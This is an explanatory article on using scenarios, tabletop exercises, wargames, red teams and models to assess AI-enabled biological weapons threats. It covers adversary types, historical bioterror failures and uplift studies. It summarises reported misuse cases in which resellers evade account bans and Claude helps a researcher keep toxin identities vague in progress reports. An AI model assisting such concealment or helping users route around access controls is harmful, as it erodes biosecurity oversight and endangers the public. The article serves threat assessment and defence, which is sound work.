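# Scenario analysis and wargaming of AI-enabled biological misuse threats

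## What these methods are and what they are used for

Scenario analysis and wargaming are ways of thinking through an event before it happens. Military staffs, emergency planners and companies have long used them. Since about 2023, analysts have also applied them to the fear that a hostile state, group or individual might use artificial intelligence to help make a biological weapon and kill large numbers of people. They write out how such an attack might unfold, have officials practice responding to it, ask experts to plan as the attacker would, or build mathematical models of the contest and its likely outcome.

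Analysts use these methods because they cannot estimate the risk from past cases, the way an insurer estimates fire risk by counting fires. No mass-casualty attack with AI-assisted biological weapons has happened, and successful biological attacks of any sort are very rare. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, gives this as the reason informed people still disagree about how worried to be. The limited evidence from real use of AI models is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of scientists using the company's Claude models in ways that could support weapons development, but it does not assert that any of them intended harm.

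Companies and governments have made decisions anyway. Anthropic's tests clearly indicated that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company says the evidence no longer rules this out for its current models, so it now restricts a wide range of biological questions, including some that honest researchers ask. In October 2026 the British government committed £165 million to AI and biosecurity, according to *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) urges the United States to assemble datasets, test facilities and experts before a crisis. Each of these choices depends on assumptions about what an attack would look like, and the methods below make those assumptions explicit enough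 to debate.

### Six methods and one invented ministry

Imagine a health ministry with a fixed sum to spend on keeping dangerous biological material out of the wrong hands. It worries about one threat actor, meaning a state, group or individual who might seek to cause harm: a small extremist group with one trained biologist and a subscription to a chatbot. The group could try to buy what it needs from commercial suppliers or steal it from a laboratory. The ministry can pay for closer checks on orders, for tighter laboratory security, or for some of each. How should it split the money? (All the numbers that follow are made up.)

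**Scenario analysis** means working through a hypothetical course of events to see which assumptions and decisions change the outcome. An analyst at the ministry would write the story from the group's formation to the hospital response, then change one thing at a time. For example, the biologist leaves, the chatbot refuses to answer, or a supplier calls the police. If the story ends the same way with or without the chatbot, the money should be spent on something other than AI, at least in this scenario.

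A **tabletop exercise** is a facilitated discussion in which participants respond to a scripted scenario revealed in stages, called moves. The ministry would seat health officials, police and laboratory managers together and tell them, in the first move, that a supplier has reported an odd order. In the second, a laboratory discovers that its inventory does not match its records. Participants would discuss who should call whom and whether the police may ask an AI company for a customer's conversations. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes basic tabletops, where the scenario stays constant while players work through a list of problems, from advanced ones, where scripted messages keep changing it.

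In a **wargame**, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences of those decisions. The ministry would now need a second team to play the extremist group, and umpires to decide what happens when the two sides' plans conflict. If the ministry's team spends heavily on checking orders, the opposing team may switch to theft, and the next move starts from that new situation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that no single definition is generally agreed, and it rejects an older NATO definition for leaving out the players' decisions. NATO's own wargaming handbook now puts those decisions first, followed by friction and feedback.

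In practice, there is no sharp line between a tabletop exercise and a wargame. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) uses both labels for the same game, in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. For someone commissioning a study, how much the players' choices change what happens next matters more than the label.

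A **red team** is a set of people assigned to plan as the adversary would, so that defenders can find weaknesses. The ministry would ask a few specialists to make a plan on paper using only the group's skills, budget and chatbot, and other experts would judge where the plan would fail. In British defence doctrine, "red teaming" more broadly means independent critical thinking, and AI companies use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave. A red team in the narrow sense can play the adversary in a wargame or work alone, with no defender reacting to it.

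A **game-theoretic model** replaces the people with mathematics. The analyst lists the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff, which is the value that player places on an outcome, and then works out what each would do if it pursued its payoffs consistently. Suppose that buying succeeds 40% of the time if the ministry spends nothing on checking orders, and 10% of the time if it spends everything there. Stealing succeeds 20% of the time with no spending on laboratory security and 10% with all of it. Let *x* be the share of the budget that goes to checking orders, and let each chance fall in a straight line as the money rises:

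- chance that buying succeeds = 0.40 − 0.30*x*
- chance that stealing succeeds = 0.10 + 0.10*x*

The group sees how the ministry has spent its money and picks the easier route. If the ministry splits the budget evenly, the group buys and succeeds 25% of the time. If the ministry spends everything on checking orders, the group steals and succeeds 20% of the time. The ministry does best by making the two routes equally hard, at *x* = 0.75, where either route succeeds 17.5% of the time.

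If the chatbot makes buying easier, the chance of success by that route might rise from 40% to 60% with no spending on order checks, while full spending would still lower it to 10%. The best share of the budget for those checks would then rise to about 83%, and the group's chance of success would rise only to about 18%. If the ministry kept its old budget split, that chance would be 22.5%. In this toy model, most of the extra danger from AI therefore comes from failing to adjust to it, which few people would work out by discussion alone. The result depends entirely on the assumed numbers and on the group knowing them.

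A **probability model** estimates how likely the harm itself is. A common form is the event tree, a diagram that splits a scenario into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. The ministry might estimate a 10% chance that such a group forms and makes an attempt in the next ten years, a 20% chance that it then gets its material (the game's 17.5%, rounded up), a 10% chance that it turns the material into a working weapon, and a 25% chance that the weapon causes mass casualties. Multiplying these gives 0.0005, or one in 2,000 over the decade. If the chatbot doubles the chance of producing a working weapon, the result becomes one in 1,000.

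The weakness of this estimate is its uncertainty. If each of the ministry's four guesses could be three times too high or too low, and all four erred in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 25 to one in 162,000. The ministry can still use such a range to decide which step to study next, but the range is not very reliable as a forecast.

Event trees were used earlier in nuclear safety, a field that also lacked a record of disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system by breaking it into smaller events that engineers could observe. The paper also explains that the method is hard to transfer to AI because it assumes that analysts can identify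 the ways of failing in advance, which does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. Deliberate attack adds a further difficulty. Unlike a pump, which does not fail in a new way when engineers install a second one, an attacker who learns of a new check may well go around it, so the ministry's spending can change the probabilities it used in the tree.

### Matching the method to the question

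The six methods answer different questions, but they are easy to confuse because a single study may use several of them and all of them start from a story about an attack. People are often disappointed when they use one method to answer a question that calls for another.

| Method | Question it suits | What the ministry would get | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Which assumptions does the outcome depend on? | A short list of assumptions worth checking | A vivid story feels more likely than it is |
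| Tabletop exercise | How would officials decide, and with what authority? | Gaps in plans, legal powers and contacts | The script takes the threat for granted |
| Wargame | How do decisions fare against an opponent who reacts? | Countermoves that nobody had planned for | One run is one possible outcome |
| Red team | What might an adversary try, and where would it get stuck? | Plans, with expert judgements of their weak points | The team may be more or less able than the real adversary |
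| Game-theoretic model | Where should a defence budget go? | A recommended split, and how it shifts | It needs payoffs that nobody has observed |
| Probability model | How likely is the harm, and which step matters most? | A range, with the steps that drive it | A product of guesses can look like a measurement |

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has run the largest recent study of how decision-makers might respond to these threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. The scenario combined the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, a global pandemic, and several states and other groups racing to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI is a "force multiplier"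 or a "game changer" for biological threats, and whether governments gain more by restricting AI models or by pursuing particular threat actors. The exercises provide evidence about how officials reason, but not about whether AI could produce such a virus, because the scenario assumed that it had.

Red-teaming, in which participants plan as an adversary would, can challenge the assumptions behind a scenario. In the workshop behind *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), groups examined one set of AI capabilities from the viewpoint of an imagined malicious actor. They found that building those capabilities into a plan made it slower and more complicated than simpler alternatives, though policy discussion at the time commonly held that biological AI tools could help such people design more dangerous pathogens. The finding covers one technology and one scenario, so it does not show that biological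 AI in general is safe. Even so, it is a reason for a ministry to consider getting a red team's opinion before writing the script for a tabletop exercise.

The UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook cautions that wargames are qualitative, that players will not repeat the same game, and that a game can illustrate that an outcome is plausible but not establish that it is probable. Yet one of its historical cases describes a game that produced an important figure. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. The game had forced the players to work out the crossing time from the available transports. This was a calculation rather than a prediction, and it would have been just as valid if they had fought the rest of the war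 differently.

The handbook recommends combining methods, using a game to identify the problem and models to examine it in detail. The invented ministry did something similar when it used the game-theoretic result in its event tree. The drawback is that an error in one method carries over into the next.

### The two kinds of AI tool

A scenario also has to specify the AI, a term that covers two different kinds of system. **Large language models**, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, explain, plan and write computer code. For example, they can explain to a student why an experiment failed. **Biological design tools** are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. They can propose a protein that does not exist in nature, though a user needs some training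 to ask for the right one and to recognise it.

Chatbots and design tools also differ in how people access them. The leading chatbots run on their developers' computers, so a company can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. Many design tools are free to download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 advanced tools the survey examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. A tabletop exercise about a chatbot therefore needs someone to play the AI company, whereas in one about a downloaded design tool there may be no company able to notice misuse.

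Analysts often associate language models and biological design tools with different dangers. *Lowering the barrier* means enabling more people to cause harms that experts could already cause. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this is the main danger from language models, because they make knowledge easier to get. *Raising the ceiling* means making the worst possible harm worse than anything possible before. Design tools are the usual candidates for this, and a report from Harvard's Belfer Center ranks AI-assisted pathogen design as the threat with the gravest long-term consequences. O'Prey and Teran conclude in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that AI is now both lowering the barrier and raising the ceiling.

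The distinction affects both the ministry's estimates and its choice of remedies. In its event tree, a lower barrier means that more groups try or more of them succeed, while a higher ceiling means only that a successful attack kills more people. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening over the decade, the expected toll is five deaths. Doubling the chance of success raises the toll to ten, and making the weapon ten times deadlier raises it to fifty. Checks on orders and refusals by chatbots work against the many would-be attackers with little skill, but intelligence work, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines may do more against a few very capable ones.

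The pairing of tool and danger is only a rule of thumb, and it is becoming less reliable. Language models can now act as agents, carrying out a series of steps and operating other software, including design tools, so a chatbot can make it easier for non-specialists to use a tool that once required a specialist. The effect also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain proportionally less from AI than weaker actors, because states start from a high level, but warn that a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a state adds it to trained staff and advanced laboratories. They also report that no published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to a working result in the laboratory. Scenarios about a raised ceiling are therefore more speculative than those about a lowered barrier, and a commissioner should expect the designers to say which kind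 they have written.

### From Prussian maps to AI scenarios

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for manoeuvring troops in a game, the Kriegsspiel, and the chief of the general staff recommended it to the whole army. Wargaming peaked between the world wars and during the second. It declined after 1945, partly because operations research, the mathematical analysis of military problems, had earned a strong reputation during the war. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the typical Cold War wargame as formulaic and narrow, with findings that were rarely shared widely.

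Related methods made more progress in those years. Analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes by the 1960s, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' history of the field, and Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, was turning scenario analysis into a recognised technique. The oil company Shell then made it famous in business by coming through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. The 1975 reactor study supplied the event tree. By the mid-1970s most of the methods in the table existed, and they had developed through work on nuclear weapons, nuclear power and oil.

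Around 2000, American organisers began to apply these methods to biology by putting senior figures through fictional outbreaks, most famously in Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, brought the format to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, in 2019 and 2020. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020) describes the second exercise, in which an engineered pathogen escapes from an illicit weapons programme in an imaginary country and kills more than 50 million people. The organisers had designed it in the autumn of 2019, and COVID-19 was spreading by the time the players met in mid-February 2020. General Carsten Breuer, who headed the German government's coronavirus crisis team, recalls in the foreword to a Bundeswehr wargaming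 handbook that he went back to the Prussian method to think through the next wave of infections.

Games about AI started separately from those about biological threats. *Intelligence Rising*, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, is about the race between states and companies. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play and ran for 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Biological misuse became part of this work in 2023, after a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that chatbots might help people without scientific training get closer to obtaining dangerous pathogens. That year, a US executive order also called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to biological and other weapons. Controlled studies of AI's effect on users followed, with mixed results. Exercises followed too, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scenario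 at Munich in February 2025, which gave AI tools to a fictional extremist group.

The two lines of work have merged quickly in RAND's series. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players acted as a committee of the US president's top security officials. Shenk and colleagues' scenario about an AI-generated virus followed six months later in the same series, with more than twice as many runs.

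## Describing the adversary: aims, skills and limits

The invented ministry's adversary is a small extremist group with one trained biologist and a chatbot. Two analysts could read that phrase and imagine groups that behave in opposite ways: one a cell whose members want to die in the attack, the other a movement that hopes to govern the region afterwards. Before anyone writes a scenario, the analyst has to fix six attributes of the threat actor:

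- **Aim:** what the actor wants the attack to achieve, and whether more deaths would help or spoil it.
- **Resources:** money, premises, people and time.
- **Skill:** what its members can do in practice. This includes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.
- **Tolerance of risk:** how large a chance of failure, arrest or self-inflicted harm it accepts before giving up.
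- **Expected survival:** whether it plans to exist afterwards. Threats of retaliation work mainly on actors that do.
- **Alternatives:** the other weapons within its reach.

People interested in biological weapons have different aims, though analysts tend to assume they all want the largest possible death toll. The Rajneeshee cult, which carried out a biological attack in Oregon in 1984, only wanted to keep people from voting in a local election. In 2001 Osama bin Laden said that al-Qaeda held chemical and nuclear weapons "as a deterrent", which is a reason to own a weapon, or to claim to, without using it.

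*Going Viral* (2022), a study by Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, classifies would-be bioterrorists separately by motive and by form of organisation. It argues that intent varies mostly with ideology, and capability mostly with organisation. The motives include apocalyptic cult, ethno-nationalist and far right, and the forms of organisation run from the lone actor to the group with a state sponsor. The study scores each from "very low" to "very high" for different types of attack. These scores are preliminary expert judgements, and the scheme leaves out states that act directly. The table below adds states and gives a starting assumption for each attribute, which evidence about a particular actor should override.

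| Attribute | State | Organised group | Lone individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Military advantage, deterrence or covert harm | Anything from local politics to the apocalypse | Often a private grudge |
| Resources | Laboratories and salaries for years | Sometimes millions, rarely steady | Savings, and perhaps an employer's premises |
| Skill | Specialists who already work together | A few trained people, perhaps in the wrong field | Usually little; a great deal in a rare insider |
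| Tolerance of risk | Low if others could trace the attack | High for members, lower for the organisation | Hard to predict |
| Expected survival | Leaders expect to stay in power | Most groups do; some cults do not | May expect capture or death |
| Alternatives | Armed forces, sabotage, cyberattack | Guns, bombs, chemicals | The same, on a smaller scale |

The lone individual's column covers people with very different levels of skill. Most have no relevant training, but a working scientist with a grudge may have more skill than any terrorist organisation. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Ackerman and his co-authors therefore give the insider a separate category. When a group recruits an insider, they use the higher of the insider's and the group's capability scores, so the ministry's group would get the biologist's score.

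That rule is better treated as an upper limit, because it assumes that the organisation lets its expert work, provides what the expert needs and listens to bad news. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-documented case, largely did not do these things.

### What the record of attacks can check

The Combating Terrorism Center article finds 38 biological attacks among the more than 200,000 events listed for 1970 to 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of terrorist attacks worldwide. That is about 0.02%. A medical study, *Bioterrorism*, found 33 in the same database over the same years, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. The counts differ because analysts have to decide what qualifies as a biological attack, and with so few cases, each decision noticeably changes the total.

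The biological share depends far more on the choice of denominator than on those five cases. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which violent non-state actors pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike the Global Terrorism Database, it includes plots that never became attacks. Biological agents were involved in 22.3% of all its events, but in only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks (9.9%). An analyst can therefore truthfully put the biological share at 0.02% of all terrorism, 10% of unconventional attacks or 22% of unconventional events, including plots. A scenario document that quotes one of these figures should also give the denominator.

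The drop from 22% to 10% suggests that many who consider using biological agents never try. Those who do try mostly choose toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. Binder finds no attack or attempt with any other kind of biological agent since 2011. A scenario in which an extremist group starts a pandemic therefore has no recent precedent, not even a failed attempt.

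Binder concludes from the Maryland data that threat actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. Yet twelve individuals in a companion database of 541 people carried out plots that killed at least five people each, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one had a known advanced education. Most of the people in that database used or sought chemicals. Someone who only wants to kill several people therefore doesn't need to master biology, and some plotters seem to realize this. Of 32 abandoned unconventional plots, at least 12 led to conventional ones. In 2016 a British couple planned a toxin attack and then turned to a bomb.

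These data have several limitations. Binder's team used only public sources and could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people. Of the remaining 148, 105 had at least some university education. This seems to conflict with the finding of low skill, but a degree is not the same as relevant training, and newspapers may be more likely to mention education when someone has a degree. Americans are probably over-represented because US courts publish more. The data exclude state programmes by design. All of the counts come from a period when few or none of the plotters had a capable chatbot.

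### Why Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda failed

Aum Shinrikyo, one of the two organisations that tried hardest to develop biological weapons, began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. It became an apocalyptic cult with about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. The cult mounted several biological attacks in the early 1990s and apparently harmed nobody. In 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

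Al-Qaeda's effort was more orderly and ended sooner. A Belfer Center timeline by the former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen describes al-Qaeda as the only group known to have pursued such weapons persistently and systematically over the long term. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the group looked for qualified microbiologists among Pakistani scientists. Documents from an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar included letters from one of these scientists to Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader. The American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 broke up the work.

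Specialists disagree about what stopped these groups, and the answer decides how much an AI tool could have changed.

One explanation for Aum's failure is that the cult lacked the right expertise. Its chief biologist had trained in agricultural and veterinary medicine and then studied viruses at the doctoral level, but the cult's main projects involved bacteria. On this view, better advice might have saved the group from basic mistakes.

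A rival explanation is tacit skill. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the interviews with cult members, some of them on death row, used in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news item the Center for a New American Security carried when the study first appeared, Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's record offers a rough test of this. Its chemical and biological programmes had the same leader and money and faced the same police, but only the chemical one killed people. That suggests the difficulty was particular to biology, although the cult may simply have had better chemists.

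The third possible explanation for the cult's failure is poor organisation. Asahara, its leader, started and restarted the biological work, apparently on whims. Members also spent time planning earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and they continued with production without evidence that the earlier steps had worked. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task. This is worrying because a later group could be more competent.

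Police delayed the cult's weapons programme without knowing about it, but later missed a chance to discover it. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land fraud. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive the biological work until 1992. Fear of being traced also kept it away from legitimate suppliers. When neighbours complained of a foul smell in 1993, officers took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

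Disruption, by military rather than police action, looks like a stronger explanation for al-Qaeda, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack* doubts that it is enough. The group carried out other attacks under the same pressure, so disruption alone does not explain why it never managed an unconventional one. Fear of massive retaliation might have held it back, but the article finds that this explanation raises as many questions as it answers.

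Bleek describes Aum's failure as "over determined", meaning that several obstacles would each have been enough to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that a group faces four independent obstacles and each has an 80% chance of stopping it. Its chance of getting past all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 625. An AI tool that removed one obstacle would raise that to one in 125, which is five times higher but still low. If the obstacles share a cause, however, such as a leader who refuses to listen to bad news, this calculation is wrong, because fixing that cause would weaken all four.

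The evidence is also thinner than the number of publications suggests. Nobody seems to have questioned the cult's members in detail about the biological programme before Danzig's team did so for its study. Bleek worked on the early stages of that study, drew on it for his own account of Aum, and co-wrote the typology described above. All three works rely on the same interviews, so citing them together does not provide independent confirmation.

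### What AI could change for each kind of actor

States rarely lack expertise. A government that wants a biological weapons programme can hire biologists, train them for years and let them fail in private. Chan and colleagues argue that AI adds proportionally little because states start from such a high level, though it can still save them time and labour.

Small groups often lack expertise. Al-Qaeda had to approach outside scientists, any of whom might refuse, talk or turn out to be an informer. A good enough AI adviser could supply some of that expertise without a recruit. How much it would help depends on why past groups failed. It would help most if a group lacks knowledge, less if it lacks hands-on skill, and possibly not at all if its leader ignores advice. Using an AI adviser also creates a new risk of detection, because the company that runs the model may notice the questions.

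Loners have the widest gap in knowledge, but they usually also lack money, premises and practical skill. Anyone writing a scenario in which AI turns an untrained individual into a mass killer has to explain how that person obtained them.

Scenario writers often forget that AI also improves the alternatives to biological weapons. The Anthropic report that disclosed the five biological cases in September 2026 also describes six involving conventional weapons. In one, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided rockets. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. If a tool makes rockets and biological weapons easier to develop by the same amount, it gives an actor no new reason to prefer biological weapons.

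### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

None of the five biological cases involves a terrorist group, and several have links to states. Anthropic names neither the scientists nor their countries.

In the first, Anthropic's automated filter blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The investigators banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

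In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mainly clerical. In the third, a customer of another reseller used the more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application, from hypothesis to statistics, in about an hour. The application concerned the virus family that includes smallpox, and its stated purpose was to weaken a virus.

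The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can serve as medicines or poisons. One researcher catalogued venom molecules and built a system for designing new ones, with painkillers as a stated goal. The other redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Claude helped with most of this work because Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge specialists working on new molecules. The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

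Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a capable one can make each request look like ordinary research. The user may also believe that the research is legitimate. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A red team playing a state programme is therefore probably wrong to assume that everyone in it knows they are building a weapon.

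The cases are weak evidence about how common misuse is. Anthropic chose them as illustrations, it sees only activity on its own platform, and because it withholds the details, outsiders cannot check its interpretation. It did search 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Analysts should also work from the company's own report, because press coverage has misapplied at least one quotation from it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that the five cases "provide evidence of capability", but the report uses those words to describe laboratory evaluations of the models. The company says the cases are not evidence of an imminent AI-assisted biological threat.

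The ministry learns almost nothing from these scenarios about a small extremist group with a chatbot, though a defence ministry worried about state laboratories would learn much more.

### Possible and plausible scenarios

A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if a particular actor, with the aims, skills and limits the analyst has specified, would have both the motive and the means to carry it out. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that American policymakers keep confusing the two when dealing with unconventional weapons. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while China's military rethinks biological warfare and Russia uses a chemical agent in Ukraine.

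They attribute this to institutional changes. After the attacks of September 2001, they write, people from related or unrelated fields took over the debate with untested scenarios. Meanwhile, the US government dismantled the channels through which specialists could object. Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a yearly conference lapsed after 2023. The government also stopped funding the Maryland data project in 2024. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as 31 December 2024.

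The record supports much of this. Biological attacks are rare, sophisticated ones are rarer, and every unconventional attack since 2021 that Binder lists took place in Ukraine or Russia. But the Maryland database, which Arnold and Mauroni want policymakers to use, leaves out states. It can show that a terrorist scenario is far-fetched, but it cannot settle the question they care about most, which is whether the money should go to countering a Chinese or Russian programme instead.

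Arnold and Mauroni's contrast between AI scenarios and state programmes also became dated quickly. A month later, Anthropic published its cases of AI use by scientists with state links. Nobody has shown that those scientists were building weapons. But a scenario about a state laboratory that uses AI fits both categories, and it is now easier to defend than one about a loner who uses AI.

Rare, extreme attacks can matter more than common, small ones. The review *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes, from past incidents, about one biological attack or crime a year, with at most tens of deaths. To illustrate with invented figures, if these incidents killed ten people a year, an attack with a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing ten million would add an average of 100 deaths a year. The historical record cannot rule out such an attack. Even if the chance of a mass-casualty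 biological attack had been 6% every year, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in the fifty years from 1970 to 2019.

Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020), which is about AI and warfare, describes "possibilistic" thinking, in which analysts who cannot calculate probabilities can instead invent scenarios outside the expected range and concentrate on their effects. Its supporters point to the attacks of September 2001, which a US investigation blamed on a "failure of imagination". Aum's nerve agent attack on Tokyo is another example. In 1989, a scenario in which a yoga teacher's followers carried out such an attack would have sounded possible but absurd.

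The reply justifies spending something on extreme scenarios, but not any particular amount, because the result depends on an invented chance. If that chance is one in 100 million instead of one in 100,000, the average falls from 100 deaths a year to one every ten years, and no evidence favours either number. The argument also works equally well for any catastrophe that somebody can describe.

The dispute matters more for some decisions than for others. The Combating Terrorism Center article recommends emphasising early warning and response to disease in general, since officials would handle a deliberate outbreak of a contagious disease much like a natural one. A ministry can justify that spending without deciding whether the extremist group in its scenario is plausible. The case for restricting researchers or surveilling a particular movement does depend on who the adversary is, so a ministry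 considering either measure should apply a strict plausibility test.

### Three errors to check for

Before accepting a scenario, a commissioner can read the description of the adversary and look for these mistakes.

1. **The adversary has no constraints.** It never runs out of money, loses a member or misunderstands an instruction. Often the writer has combined a state's laboratories, a cult's aims and a loner's invisibility in one actor. Ask the writer to name the attribute most likely to stop the plot, and to say what happens when it does.

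2. **The adversary never considers a simpler weapon.** Aum turned to chemicals, and at least 12 of the 32 abandoned plots in the Maryland data turned into conventional ones. The description should give a reason for choosing biology that would persuade the group's own members, and a reason for persisting after the first failure.

3. **The adversary thinks like the analyst.** Intelligence officers call this mirror-imaging. An analyst who lived through COVID-19 may assume that its death toll made contagious weapons attractive to every extremist, when a nationalist movement would see a disease that kills its own supporters. The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone weighs costs and benefits as a civil servant would. Asahara decided, after his biological attacks kept failing, that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

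## Deciding how much help AI gives

The invented ministry's event tree used a made-up assumption that a chatbot could double the extremist group's chance of making a working weapon. Every scenario about AI and biological weapons contains a similar figure or an equivalent statement, such as "with the chatbot's help, the group solves its production problems". Analysts call this assumed increase **uplift**, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with other available means.

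Experts can check an assumption about how much AI helps only if it specifies the user, the task, the resources the user would have without AI, the safeguards on the tool, and the date. "The chatbot doubles the group's chances" is too vague. The ministry might instead write: "A biologist with no experience of weapons work, using the best chatbot of December 2026 with its safety filters off, completes the laboratory stage within a year 20% of the time. With search engines, textbooks and videos but no AI, the same person completes it 10% of the time." An expert can then object that the work would take two years, or that the group would never get the unfiltered version.

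Scenario writers most often leave out the comparison with what people could do without AI. A chatbot's answer can look alarming and still give no uplift if the same information is on the first page of a web search. To measure uplift, researchers need a control group of similar people who attempt the same task without AI.

### The same models on screen and at the bench

Two teams published studies of this kind in February 2026, comparing novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Both teams used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The team that set tasks at a computer found a large effect, while the team that set tasks in a laboratory found a small one, or possibly none.

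In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. They recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with technical backgrounds but little biology. The ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Each of the 47 typically did one longer coding or design task, either with AI or without. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and novices did better with AI on seven of them. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored an average of 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

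Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as the controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they grow faster than the chance itself. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. For a step in an event tree with a 50% chance of success, multiplying that chance by 4.16 gives an impossible 208%, while multiplying the odds gives a chance of 81%.

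The study has some weaknesses. Ten people supplied the answers to the short questions, and some participants had tested language models before, so they may have used them better than most novices would. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices if they took longer. On the other hand, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In one set of questions the models scored 61% and the assisted novices 42%, so a user who knew when to trust the model would have gained more.

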